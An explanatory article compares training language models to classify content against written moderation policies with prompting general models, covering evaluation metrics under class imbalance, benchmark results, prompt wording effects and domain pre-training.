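# Training language models to classify content against written policies, compared with prompting a general model

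## What it means to classify content against a written policy

Policy-based content classification is the task of deciding whether a piece of content breaks a written set of rules, called a *policy*. The policy sets out which content is a violation, defines terms and lists exceptions. The content is mostly posts on online platforms and, increasingly, conversations with AI systems. Platforms first automated this work with keyword filters and databases of known bad files, and later with machine-learning models trained on human reviewers' labels. With language models, a platform can also give a general-purpose model the policy and ask for a verdict, or train a model specifically to classify. These two options differ in accuracy, running cost and how closely the verdicts follow the policy's wording.

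Written policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words of policy at the social network Bluesky, 9,412 at X, 10,643 at TikTok and 26,298 at Meta. More than 21,000 of Meta's words are enforcement details, which define what each prohibition covers and exempts.

### The task

Formally, the task is to estimate a probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, start from a piece of content C and a policy P and ask how likely it is that C violates P. Their model's input joins three texts: an instruction I, the policy and the content. The quantity they want is

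Pr(y = 1 | I, P, C)

where y = 1 stands for a violation and y = 0 for no violation. The policy is part of what the probability depends on, just as the content is. Without a P there is nothing for C to violate.

A small invented case shows how much hangs on this. Suppose a neighbourhood forum has the following policy:

> Members may not offer medicine to one another. To offer means to sell, swap or give away. As an exception, members may offer medicine that pharmacies sell without a prescription.

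A member writes: "Moving abroad on Friday. Unopened box of prescription antibiotics, free to whoever wants it." This post violates the policy. Suppose the forum then replaces the policy's last sentence with a different exception that lets members give away any unopened medicine. The same post is now allowed, although the prohibition and the definition have not changed. The new exception may well be unwise, but that doesn't affect the correct label. A model that has learned the general idea that people shouldn't give away antibiotics online will wrongly keep flagging the post under the new policy.

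Real policies turn on details of the same sort. In a sample hate-speech policy that Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, wrote for language models, a plan to attack members of a religion falls into the most severe category, while the same plan against members of a profession falls outside it, because the policy does not list professions among its protected groups. For this reason Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, reject the assumption that each piece of content has a single correct label. *Case as Judge* (2026) builds the point into a dataset of 50,000 social media posts, in which a change of policy alters the labels of 10,000. (The researchers constructed the set to include such changes, so the one-in-five rate is no guide to how often real revisions have this effect.)

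In practice, the correct label is whatever careful human readers of the policy decide. Two members of Majumdar's team labelled each of 4,000 posts for their Bluesky benchmark, and a third settled the disagreements. The first two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for this kind of work, but the two still disagreed on some posts despite knowing the policy well, and a model's "error" on such a post may also be a defensible reading.

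### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

Every language model begins with *pre-training*. Developers run a huge quantity of text through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so that it gets better at predicting text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model becomes broadly competent with language, but developers have not yet trained it to say which posts break which rules.

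*Fine-tuning* comes after pre-training and is far smaller. Developers adjust a pre-trained model's weights using examples of the target task, which for classification are pieces of content paired with verdicts. The model they start from is called the *base model*. The fine-tuned model differs from it only in the extra training, so comparing the two is the fairest test of what that training achieved. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones.

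In *zero-shot prompting*, the operator puts the policy and the content into the prompt of a *general model* and asks for a verdict, without changing the model's weights. A general model is one that its developers trained for many tasks, with no special training in classifying content. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt contains a handful, but the model still undergoes no training on them. Policies often include their own examples, which blurs the distinction a little. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends ending a policy with four to six short examples near the line between violation and non-violation.

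When people describe a moderation model as "pre-trained to classify" content, they usually mean fine-tuned. NVIDIA's documentation page *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes how Meta made its safety classifier Llama Guard 4 by cutting down the already pre-trained Llama 4 Scout and then training it for safety classification, with no additional pre-training in between. Moderation models are normally made from general models in this way, and the eleven moderation systems that Chakrabarti and colleagues list are all built on one (a Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Granite or OpenAI GPT model). Some researchers add a second round of broad training, properly called *further pre-training*, before training on any policy's labels, but this is much less common. Nearly all the systems on both sides of the comparison therefore share the same kind of general pre-training and differ in what was done after it.

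### Four routes from policy to verdict

The oldest method is to train a model on labeled examples alone. Annotators study the policy and label thousands of posts, the model trains on the posts and their labels, and in use it receives only a post. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an OpenAI system of this type, a small GPT model fine-tuned to score text in eight categories of harm. Such a *label-only classifier* "never actually sees the safety policy" (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), so it has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples have in common.

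A *fixed-taxonomy model* is a language model fine-tuned to classify content under one taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories with short definitions. One example is the first Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues built at Meta and describe in *Llama Guard* (2023). It has six categories, and their descriptions appear in its prompt in both training and use. It is also a *guard model*, which screens the messages people send to an AI system and the system's replies. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) does the same job with four types of harm. Inan and colleagues report some success with new categories in the prompt, so "fixed" describes the training and is not a hard limit on use.

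Developers can instead train a model to apply whatever policy it is given. Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the verdict under that policy, and the same content may appear in another example with a different policy and the opposite verdict. The operator can then supply any policy, including one that never appeared in training. CoPE and gpt-oss-safeguard are *policy-conditioned models* of this kind.

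Prompting a general model needs no moderation training. In the simplest version, described by Willner and Chakrabarti, someone writes a policy document and gives it to the model together with the text to classify. A policy-conditioned model takes the same kind of input when in use, but whatever ability the general model has to apply the rules comes from its general training.

### Measuring accuracy

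Most classifiers can produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues choose theirs using a validation set, which is labelled content kept apart from the training data, to meet a target for one of the measures below or to balance the consequences of different errors.

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are violations. *Recall* is the share of violations that the model flags. Raising the threshold usually buys precision at the expense of recall, since the model then flags only the cases with the highest scores. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two,

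F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it stays low if either of them is low. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly useless here because violations are rare. When Markov and colleagues sampled OpenAI's traffic at random, 3.4% of the samples fell into any undesired category, and among user prompts only 0.04% involved self-harm. A program that never flagged anything would have been right on 96.6% of the random samples.

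When violations are rare, even a low rate of wrong flags can also make precision low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are violations. A model catches 90 of them, so its recall is 90%, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 posts, which is 495. Of the 585 posts it flags, 90 are violations, so its precision is about 15% and its F1 is about 0.26. The wrong flags outnumber the right ones by more than five to one because there are 99 harmless posts for every violation.

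Now give the same model 10,000 posts of which half are violations. It catches 4,500 and wrongly flags 250, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. Nothing about the model has changed. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the general formula:

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Here r is recall, f is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that the model flags), and s is the share of test items that violate the policy. Changing s alone changes precision and therefore F1, but not r or f.

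Brabec and colleagues also show that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse. Suppose a second model flags much less than the first, catching only 60% of violations but wrongly flagging only 0.5% of harmless posts:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 when 1% of posts are violations | F1 when 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 5% | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Second model | 60% | 0.5% | 0.57 | 0.75 |

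The first model would score higher on a benchmark where half the examples are violations, but on a platform where one post in a hundred is a violation, the second model's F1 is more than twice the first's.

Published test sets can contain a far higher share of hateful content than real traffic. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, reports that 0.16% of real tweets were hateful, against 31% of the items in English hate-speech datasets. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared how publicly available hate-speech detectors performed on test sets and on real tweets, using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds in one figure. The detectors averaged 87.2% on short test sentences written to probe known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets, of which 0.7% were hateful. The score on random tweets was low partly because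 hateful tweets are rare, but also because the detectors gave high scores to tweets that were rude without being hateful, which far outnumber the hateful ones.

A model with low precision can still be useful. In the Nigerian data, people could find 60% of the hateful tweets by reviewing only the 1% of all tweets that a model ranked highest. About one in ten of the tweets they reviewed would be hateful, which is far too few for automatic removal but would save a review team a lot of work.

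One remedy is to calculate precision for the share of violations expected in practice, instead of taking it directly from the test set. Brabec and colleagues advise first measuring recall and the false-positive rate as exactly as possible, on whatever mix of content allows it, and then using the formula to work out precision. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes a related proposal from image recognition to compute every system's precision at one standard ratio.

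Neither correction helps when the test sets also differ in difficulty, as the Bluesky benchmark shows. Given Bluesky's full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of them violations, and 0.92 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already flagged, 83.7% of them violations. Its recall also rose, from 0.67 to 0.97. A change in the share of violations cannot raise recall, so the violations in the flagged set must have been easier to spot. Despite the higher F1, the harmless posts in that set were harder to classify. The published precision and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged about 110 of the 163 harmless posts there, compared with about 15 of the 973 in the random set. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 on the random posts. It scored 0.91 on the flagged set only because it had flagged every post in it, which gives an F1 of 0.91 when 83.7% of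 the posts are violations.

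## Giving a general model the policy in its prompt

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public account of zero-shot prompting with a policy. Policy experts first label a small "golden set" of examples, and GPT-4 then labels the same examples given only the policy. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarify the wording that caused the confusion and run the set again. OpenAI reported that this shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, but gave almost no experimental detail.

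### What the prompt contains

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) used one of the plainest prompts to have Google's PaLM 2 models classify 50,000 English comments under four of the company's policies. The prompt gave the policy as a numbered list, asked whether the comment violated it, quoted the comment and ended with the word "Answer". The model could produce only one token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers counted "Yes" as a violation. Half the comments in each test were violations. Without examples in the prompt, the larger PaLM 2 model agreed with Google's human reviewers on 87.2% of comments for harassment, 88.1% for violent extremism, 90.1% for hate speech and 98.3% for election misinformation.

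Other prompts contain much more. The sample prompt that Liu and colleagues published includes the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. It then lists the policies as numbered steps and asks for a yes or no on each before the overall verdict. At TikTok, Beliaev, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing GPT for Video Understanding*, gave GPT-4o the policy along with a video's frames, transcript and hashtags, and asked for a chain of reasoning followed by a score from 0 to 100. Unlike a bare "Yes", a score lets the operator choose a threshold. But the model generates the score as ordinary text, so there is no guarantee that 80% of the videos scored 80 are violations.

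### Arranging a long policy

Willner and Chakrabarti give the most specific advice on layout. They base it on their own experiments and on running moderation teams, but they don't publish measurements. They recommend headings, lists and bold type for defined terms. They think of the categories as a series of sieves, where content that fits an early category never reaches the later ones. They therefore recommend putting the most common category first, which often means starting with what the platform allows, and putting a narrow category before a broader one that contains it. Within each category, they list exclusions before inclusions, because most content that resembles a violation isn't one.

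Accuracy can also fall when the prompt is long. When Thomas and colleagues put all four Google policies, 40 clauses in total, into one prompt, the larger model's accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points on harassment and by 13.7 on election misinformation. The election rules came last in the prompt, and the researchers suspect that this is why accuracy fell most on them. They tried only one order, so the explanation is untested. PaLM 2 is also an old model, and newer ones seem to handle long policies better.

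### Breaking the policy into yes/no questions

Another approach is to ask several small questions and combine the answers with fixed logic. The medicine rule of the invented neighbourhood forum would become three questions:

1. Does the post offer to sell, swap or give something away?
2. Is that thing medicine?
3. Do pharmacies sell it without a prescription?

A post violates the policy if the answers are yes, yes and no. If the forum changes its exception, it replaces only the third question.

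Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, built a system at LinkedIn that breaks a policy into yes-or-no questions. Their commercial spam policy starts with a question about intent (is this post promoting or selling something?), followed by a question for each prohibited product. A post is spam if the answers to the intent question and at least one product question are yes. For most posts the answer to the intent question is no, so the system rarely has to ask the others. The researchers fine-tuned their models to answer the questions, so the results don't measure prompting alone, but they suggest that the format helps. With the threshold set for 95% precision, the question-answering models averaged 48.2% recall on spam, against 41.4% for ordinary classifiers built on the same base models. On prohibited products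 that neither kind of model had seen in training, the question-answering models' recall was 33.7%, against 11.4% for the ordinary classifiers.

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) at Zefr, an advertising technology company, used the same idea without training. They turned each rule into a question, such as whether a video features alcohol, put the questions to general models and combined the answers with Boolean logic. At TikTok, Beliaev's team split a 713-word clickbait policy into its eight subcategories and had GPT-4o score each one separately. The mean, maximum and weighted sum of the eight scores all worked better than one prompt with the whole policy. The weighted sum also beat TikTok's production model at high precision, but choosing the weights requires labelled videos, so that version is not strictly zero-shot.

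The rule for combining the answers matters as much as the questions. Suppose a policy has ten prohibitions, and the model wrongly answers yes to each question for 2% of harmless posts. If a single yes is enough for a violation and the mistakes are independent, the system will wrongly flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless posts. If a violation also requires a yes to a question about intent, and the model wrongly answers yes to that question for 10% of harmless posts, the rate falls to about 1.8%.

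### ModerationBench

The fullest test of policy prompting on a platform's ordinary posts is ModerationBench, the Bluesky benchmark of Majumdar and colleagues. It has 4,000 posts, many with images, in four subsets of 1,000:

| Subset | How the researchers chose the posts | Violations, by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all public posts, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine of its labels | 83.7% |
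| Near-moderated | Posts without a Bluesky label that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified accounts of news media, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% |

The near-moderated posts are there to reveal violations that Bluesky missed, and the safe posts to catch models that flag too much.

The two researchers who labelled the posts began with a pilot of 100, discussed their disagreements and wrote a shared codebook. They looked at each post's text and images but not at the surrounding thread or linked pages. Their agreement (the kappa of 0.813 mentioned earlier) varied a lot between subsets. They agreed on every safe post but disagreed on 163 of the moderated ones, mostly over rudeness, intolerance and threats. They initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the number of violations they eventually found in that subset. None of the labellers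 was a professional moderator.

The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into three parts. The *labels* are eleven terms, such as "rude" and "threat", each defined in one sentence, totalling 242 words. The *rationale* is the 1,574 words of Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain its principles. The *details* are 1,198 words on what each label covers and exempts. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers reconstructed the details. They had Claude Sonnet, a general model, draft rules from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses. They also added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. They tried four prompts: labels alone, labels with rationale, labels with details, and all three together. The model had to return the one label that fitted best, or "no moderation".

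With all three parts in the prompt, the best models did far better than Bluesky's own moderation system on random posts:

| | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
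| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0 |

Bluesky has a zero in the last column because the researchers picked those posts from ones it had not labelled. None of the four general models flagged any safe posts. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have downloadable weights, and each ran on a single high-end chip. The researchers also tested two guard models, which did worse on random posts than the general models they were compared with.

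The random subset is the closest to real traffic, but its scores are imprecise because it contains so few violations. The reported share of 2.7% means 27 in 1,000 posts, though an appendix gives 2.4%, and the published recall figures fit 24 violations better than 27. If the true number is 24, Gemini 3.5 and Gemma 4 caught 16 each, and the gap between their F1 scores comes entirely from false alarms, 13 for Gemini and 22 for Gemma. A difference of nine false alarms in a thousand posts is weak evidence for ranking two models, and they score almost the same on the near-moderated posts, which include about 346 violations. If Gemini had caught two more violations or two fewer, its F1 would have been about 0.65 or 0.55. The 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 0.47 to 0.82.

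The advantage over Bluesky's system is much more certain. The two best models caught 16 of the violations and Bluesky's system caught three, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. But Bluesky's system had no false alarms, which might matter more to a platform that removes posts automatically.

### How much detail to give

Given only the labels, the models flagged many more random posts than the human labellers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Adding the rationale had a smaller and less consistent effect.

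The detailed rules helped partly because they gave the models exceptions that the human labellers were already applying. The definition of the rudeness label includes "crude language", which on its own would cover a post that swears about a late train. The detailed rules exempt crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group, and they exempt hyperbole and dark humour from the threats label. The labellers' codebook had similar rules for figurative violence and political criticism.

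Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same verdict under all four prompts for 95% and 96% of random posts, respectively. But most of those posts are obviously harmless, and violations are so rare that different verdicts on the remaining 4 or 5% can change F1 substantially.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) also found that more detailed policies help. In that study, a language model searched the web and drafted a policy from a short description of the domain. Two small models scored a higher F1 with these drafts than with definitions alone or with a few labelled examples.

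TikTok seems to have had the opposite experience. When Beliaev and colleagues cut the policy on sensitive and mature themes from 4,023 words to 96, GPT-4o's AUC, a measure of performance across all thresholds, rose from 0.73 to 0.79. With the long version, GPT-4o missed about four in five violations but wrongly flagged almost nothing. It missed fewer with the short version and raised only a few more false alarms.

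The two findings are easier to reconcile if a detailed policy generally makes a model less likely to flag content. That would have helped on Bluesky, where the models were flagging too much, and hurt on TikTok, where GPT-4o was already flagging too little. This can't be the whole explanation, because flagging more across the board does not raise AUC. The long policy must also have made GPT-4o worse at telling violations from harmless videos. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newer models in the Bluesky test handled about 3,000 words without obvious trouble, but that test doesn't show whether they would do as well with a policy as long as Meta's.

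### Adding past decisions as examples

Operators can also show the model how the platform decided earlier cases. Majumdar's team tested this by combining the short labels with ten posts that Bluesky had moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts. The team chose the moderated posts in three ways: at random, by how typical each was of its label, or by how closely each resembled the post under review.

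Typical examples worked better than the other kinds of examples, but none of the three models did much better with them than with the full written policy. On random posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the policy, GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 and 0.41, and Gemma 4 scored 0.47 and 0.52. The examples also made the prompts much longer. Labelling the whole benchmark with Gemini 3.5 cost $113 with typical examples and $41 with the written policy. With GPT-5.6 it cost $2,001 and $63. Gemma 4, which the team ran on its own hardware, took about six and a half times as long per post with the examples.

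Examples that closely resembled the post gave the worst results. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples and 28.7% with similar ones, and many of the extra false positives were for rudeness. But similar examples had helped at Google, where Thomas's team gave the larger PaLM 2 model the three most similar violations and the two most similar harmless comments. Accuracy on harassment was 90.1%, compared with 87.2% with no examples and 86.2% with five the researchers picked by hand.

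The harmless examples may explain the difference. Google's were ordinary comments that reviewers had cleared, and many came close to breaking a rule. The Bluesky team took its harmless examples from sources such as news organisations and universities. A model reviewing a harmless post with a swear word would get many similar examples that Bluesky had labelled and hardly any that it had allowed.

The examples also need correct labels. When the Google researchers reversed the label on one of the five examples, accuracy on harassment fell to 86.8%, below the result with no examples. Examples can still help a lot where the written prompt alone does badly. In *Case as Judge*, zero-shot prompting had a precision of 50.9% on hateful posts, and a fixed set of examples raised it to 65.4%.

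### Results on other platforms' rules

Prompted models have done less well elsewhere. TikTok could compare GPT-4o with its production systems in five categories. The production systems, most of them trained on human labels, had the higher AUC in four, by margins ranging from 0.06 for shocking content to 0.22 for sensitive and mature themes. The two tied in the fifth, videos that show only a still image, where TikTok used hand-written rules because it had too little data to train a classifier.

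Reddit is harder still, because each community writes its own rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports results on PluRule, a benchmark of paired Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke a specific rule of its community and the other counts as compliant. The model has to name the broken rule or say that none was broken. A program that never flags anything scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and 57.7% when it also saw the surrounding context. With the comment alone, it named the right rule for 40.9% of the violations and flagged about 31% of the compliant comments. These results are weak, although naming the exact rule is a stricter test than answering yes or no, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a recent model.

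Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev, a model that reads instructions as a language model does but returns a choice and a probability instead of written text. They gave it the full list of rules, with and without five similar past decisions. Adding the past decisions raised its score from 48.4% to 53.6% on PluRule, a Reddit test set. In six large communities, which had many more past decisions to draw on, the score rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. On sentences labelled under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy, it rose from 29.4% to 51.6%. Perhaps the written rules leave out part of what moderators enforce, and past decisions fill it in. The benefit depends on the model, however, as a second system of the same type, Laya, gained 1.4 points on PluRule and lost 1.4 in the six communities.

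### Sensitivity to wording

A general model can give different verdicts when the same policy is worded or formatted differently. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify with GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. Trying to keep the policy's meaning, they rewrote it with different punctuation, with bullet points and sections, more concisely, at greater length, and in a style meant for human annotators. The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy version was the least. Switching the format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also changed accuracy.

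The repunctuated and concise versions had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Overall accuracy doesn't measure how often this happens. Two prompts that are each wrong 21% of the time could make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on as many as 42% of requests. The prompts look interchangeable to a platform comparing their accuracy, but its choice determines whether some users' requests are blocked or allowed.

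The effect can be much larger in small models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested the effect of rewording the policy instruction or swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On XSTest, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 97% of the harmless items with the original prompt, 33% with the letters swapped, and 49% with the instruction reworded. On another benchmark, swapping the letters made Gemma 2 9B flag too little instead of too much, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed on XSTest. All three models are small and fairly old, so these figures are a poor guide to current large models, but they are a good reason for operators to test several wordings on labelled content before trusting one, as Palla and colleagues recommend.

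### Policies that allow two readings

Some disagreements come from the policy itself. Majumdar's team looked at moderated posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had chosen different labels, and asked both models to explain their choices and quote the rules behind them. One post read: "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 called it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence toward individuals or groups. Qwen 3.5 called it safe and quoted the rule that allows provocative political commentary. Both rules are in the policy, and it doesn't state which one wins. (The models gave these explanations after their verdicts, so the quoted rules may not be what produced them.)

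Two of the researchers then independently judged which model had made the better decision, with "both" and "neither" as options. Their kappa was 0.27, far below the 0.813 for the benchmark's labels. Lower agreement was to be expected, since two capable models had disagreed on these posts and the judges had more options. Results varied with the labels in dispute. Where Gemma 4 labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen 3.5 labelled it "porn", the judges preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. Where one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the judges agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

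Even with a better model, the platform would have to settle cases like these by deciding what it wants and writing it into the policy. A sentence on whether general approval of violence counts as a threat would settle the Nazi-punching post. Comparing two models' verdicts is an easy way to find the passages in the policy that need work.

Clearer wording has limits. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that meaning depends on context, time and intention, so moderation also needs deliberation and appeals. Thomas and colleagues provide some evidence that context matters. They checked 100 of the comments that Google's reviewers had judged harmless, and could not decide on 15 of them without seeing the page where the comment appeared. One was "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which might be a threat or a comment about a video game.

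## Pre-training aimed at classification

Developers almost never pre-train a language model specifically to classify content, but some give it further pre-training before they fine-tune it. They either continue training it to predict text, using text from the domain where it will be used, such as abusive comments on Reddit, or train it on a related task, usually judging whether one sentence follows from another. The related task requires labelled examples, but none have to come from the platform or its policy.

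Much of this research uses *encoders*, which are usually far smaller than the general models that people prompt. An encoder such as BERT processes a whole text at once and turns it into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It doesn't generate replies, so an operator can't prompt it with a policy for a verdict. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested three encoders straight after general pre-training, on 22 English datasets covering topics, sentiment, intentions and emotions. Each encoder gave a text the label whose numbers were closest to the text's. The average macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the individual labels) was only 0.27 to 0.30.

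### More text from the same domain

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, adapted BERT to abusive language in three steps:

1. They collected about 1.5 million English messages from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. Nobody labelled the messages individually, and only 17% contained a word from a list of offensive terms.
2. They hid some of the words in each message and trained BERT to guess them, going through the collection 100 times. This took 18 days on one chip.
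3. They fine-tuned the resulting model on labelled tweets, and fine-tuned the original BERT on the same tweets with the same settings.

The second step changes what the model predicts but doesn't make it a classifier. When the researchers had both models fill in the blank in "Women are ___", BERT's first guess was "excluded" and HateBERT's was an insult. HateBERT had learned how people in those communities write, but it hadn't been shown which messages break a rule.

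After fine-tuning, macro F1 on offensive language was 0.809 for HateBERT and 0.803 for BERT, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. HateBERT's advantage was clearer on abusive language (0.765 against 0.727 for BERT) and on hate speech against women and migrants (0.516 against 0.480).

The offensive and abusive datasets contain the same tweets, labelled under different definitions. A swear word aimed at nobody counts as offensive but not as abusive. A model can learn that distinction only from the labels, regardless of how much pre-training on Reddit it has had. The extra pre-training also didn't reliably help when models were fine-tuned on one definition and tested on another. HateBERT fine-tuned on the hate-speech data did worse than BERT on both of the other datasets (0.543 against 0.572 on offensive language, and 0.555 against 0.590 on abusive language), though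 it did slightly better in the other four pairings of training and test data.

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, had already tested the method more broadly, though not on moderation. They trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, further on scientific papers, news or Amazon reviews before fine-tuning it. As a control, they continued pre-training on text from an irrelevant domain instead.

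| Task | Labelled training examples | F1 without the extra stage | F1 after text from the right domain | F1 after text from an irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 18,040 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of citations | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
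| Partisan news | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topics | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Pre-training on the irrelevant text lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, so the benefit doesn't come from more training alone. It also seems to depend on the number of labelled examples. The four tasks with fewer than 5,000 gained 5.0 points on average, and the other four gained 0.6. Much of the larger gain comes from the citation task, which had only 139 test items, but without it the average is still 2.5. A platform that already has hundreds of thousands of reviewers' decisions would probably gain little from this stage.

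Further pre-training on only the text of the task's own training examples, with the labels removed, takes less compute. It improved on plain RoBERTa in all eight tasks, and in five of them it beat pre-training on the much larger collection of domain text.

### Further pre-training of larger models

Two Chinese social media companies have published results for larger models. At one of them, Xiaohongshu, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025, *RedOne*) further pre-trained Qwen2.5 on 20 billion tokens of general and social media text, then fine-tuned it on labelled tasks, and finally trained it to prefer better answers. On a benchmark of eight social media tasks, such as choosing hashtags, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.9 with all three stages and 65.0 without the further pre-training. With the further pre-training alone it scored 53.3, and fine-tuning then raised this to 65.1, so most of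 the improvement came from the labelled tasks. The further pre-training also lowered the score on general tests by half a point.

None of the eight tasks is moderation. In live use, RedOne reduced the exposure of harmful posts by 11.23% compared with Xiaohongshu's earlier single-task models, but that figure is for the whole training process, so the effect of the further pre-training alone is unknown.

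*Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model for text and images at Hello Group. During a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, which the paper calls mid-training, the model's average recall across seven moderation categories rose from 57.1% to 94.4%. The model was already learning the task itself in this stage, because 646,000 of the 2.8 million examples were moderation data, both positive and negative, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of broad training. Recall is also a generous measure because it ignores false alarms.

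Zhang and colleagues also compared their model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without examples, at reading disguised text in images. The finished model recovered 82.8% of the characters in the violating text, and Gemini recovered 76.7%. After mid-training, their model recovered only 75.4%, so its lead came from later training. Reading the characters is only a first step towards judging whether a post violates a policy.

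No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a current large model on the same moderation labels with and without further pre-training on platform text, then compared the two. That comparison would settle whether the extra pre-training still helps. The benefit might well be smaller than it was for BERT, since current models have already been trained on far more informal online writing.

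### Turning a rule into a sentence to check

Training on *entailment* lets a model apply labels it has never seen, unlike training on domain text, which makes it familiar with how people write. Each training example is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, marked to show whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To classify a text, the operator uses it as the premise and writes the label as a hypothesis. For example, Aarab's hypothesis for positive Amazon reviews states that the overall sentiment within the review is positive.

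The invented medicine rule from earlier shows how this works for a policy. The premise is the post giving away an unopened box of prescription antibiotics. The first hypothesis is "The writer is offering medicine to someone." Suppose the model gives raw scores of 3.0 for "follows", 0.5 for "neither" and −1.0 for "contradicts". The probability that the hypothesis follows is then

e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^0.5 + e^−1.0) ≈ 0.91

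The forum's exception becomes a second hypothesis, "Pharmacies sell this medicine without a prescription". The post contradicts this hypothesis, so the exception doesn't apply and the post's offer of medicine is a violation. If the forum changes its exception to allow unopened medicine, the operator replaces the second hypothesis with "The medicine is unopened", without collecting any labels. The new hypothesis follows from the post, so the post is now allowed.

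The method is close to asking yes-or-no questions, and somebody still has to write the logic that combines the answers. The policy's writers also have to decide how to treat a "neither" verdict. For example, if someone offers "leftover painkillers" without saying whether they are unopened, the writers have to decide whether the exception covers the post.

In Aarab's tests, training the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large on five entailment datasets raised its macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.60, with no labelled examples from the 22 test datasets. Among the encoders trained this way, those that were better at entailment were also better at classification.

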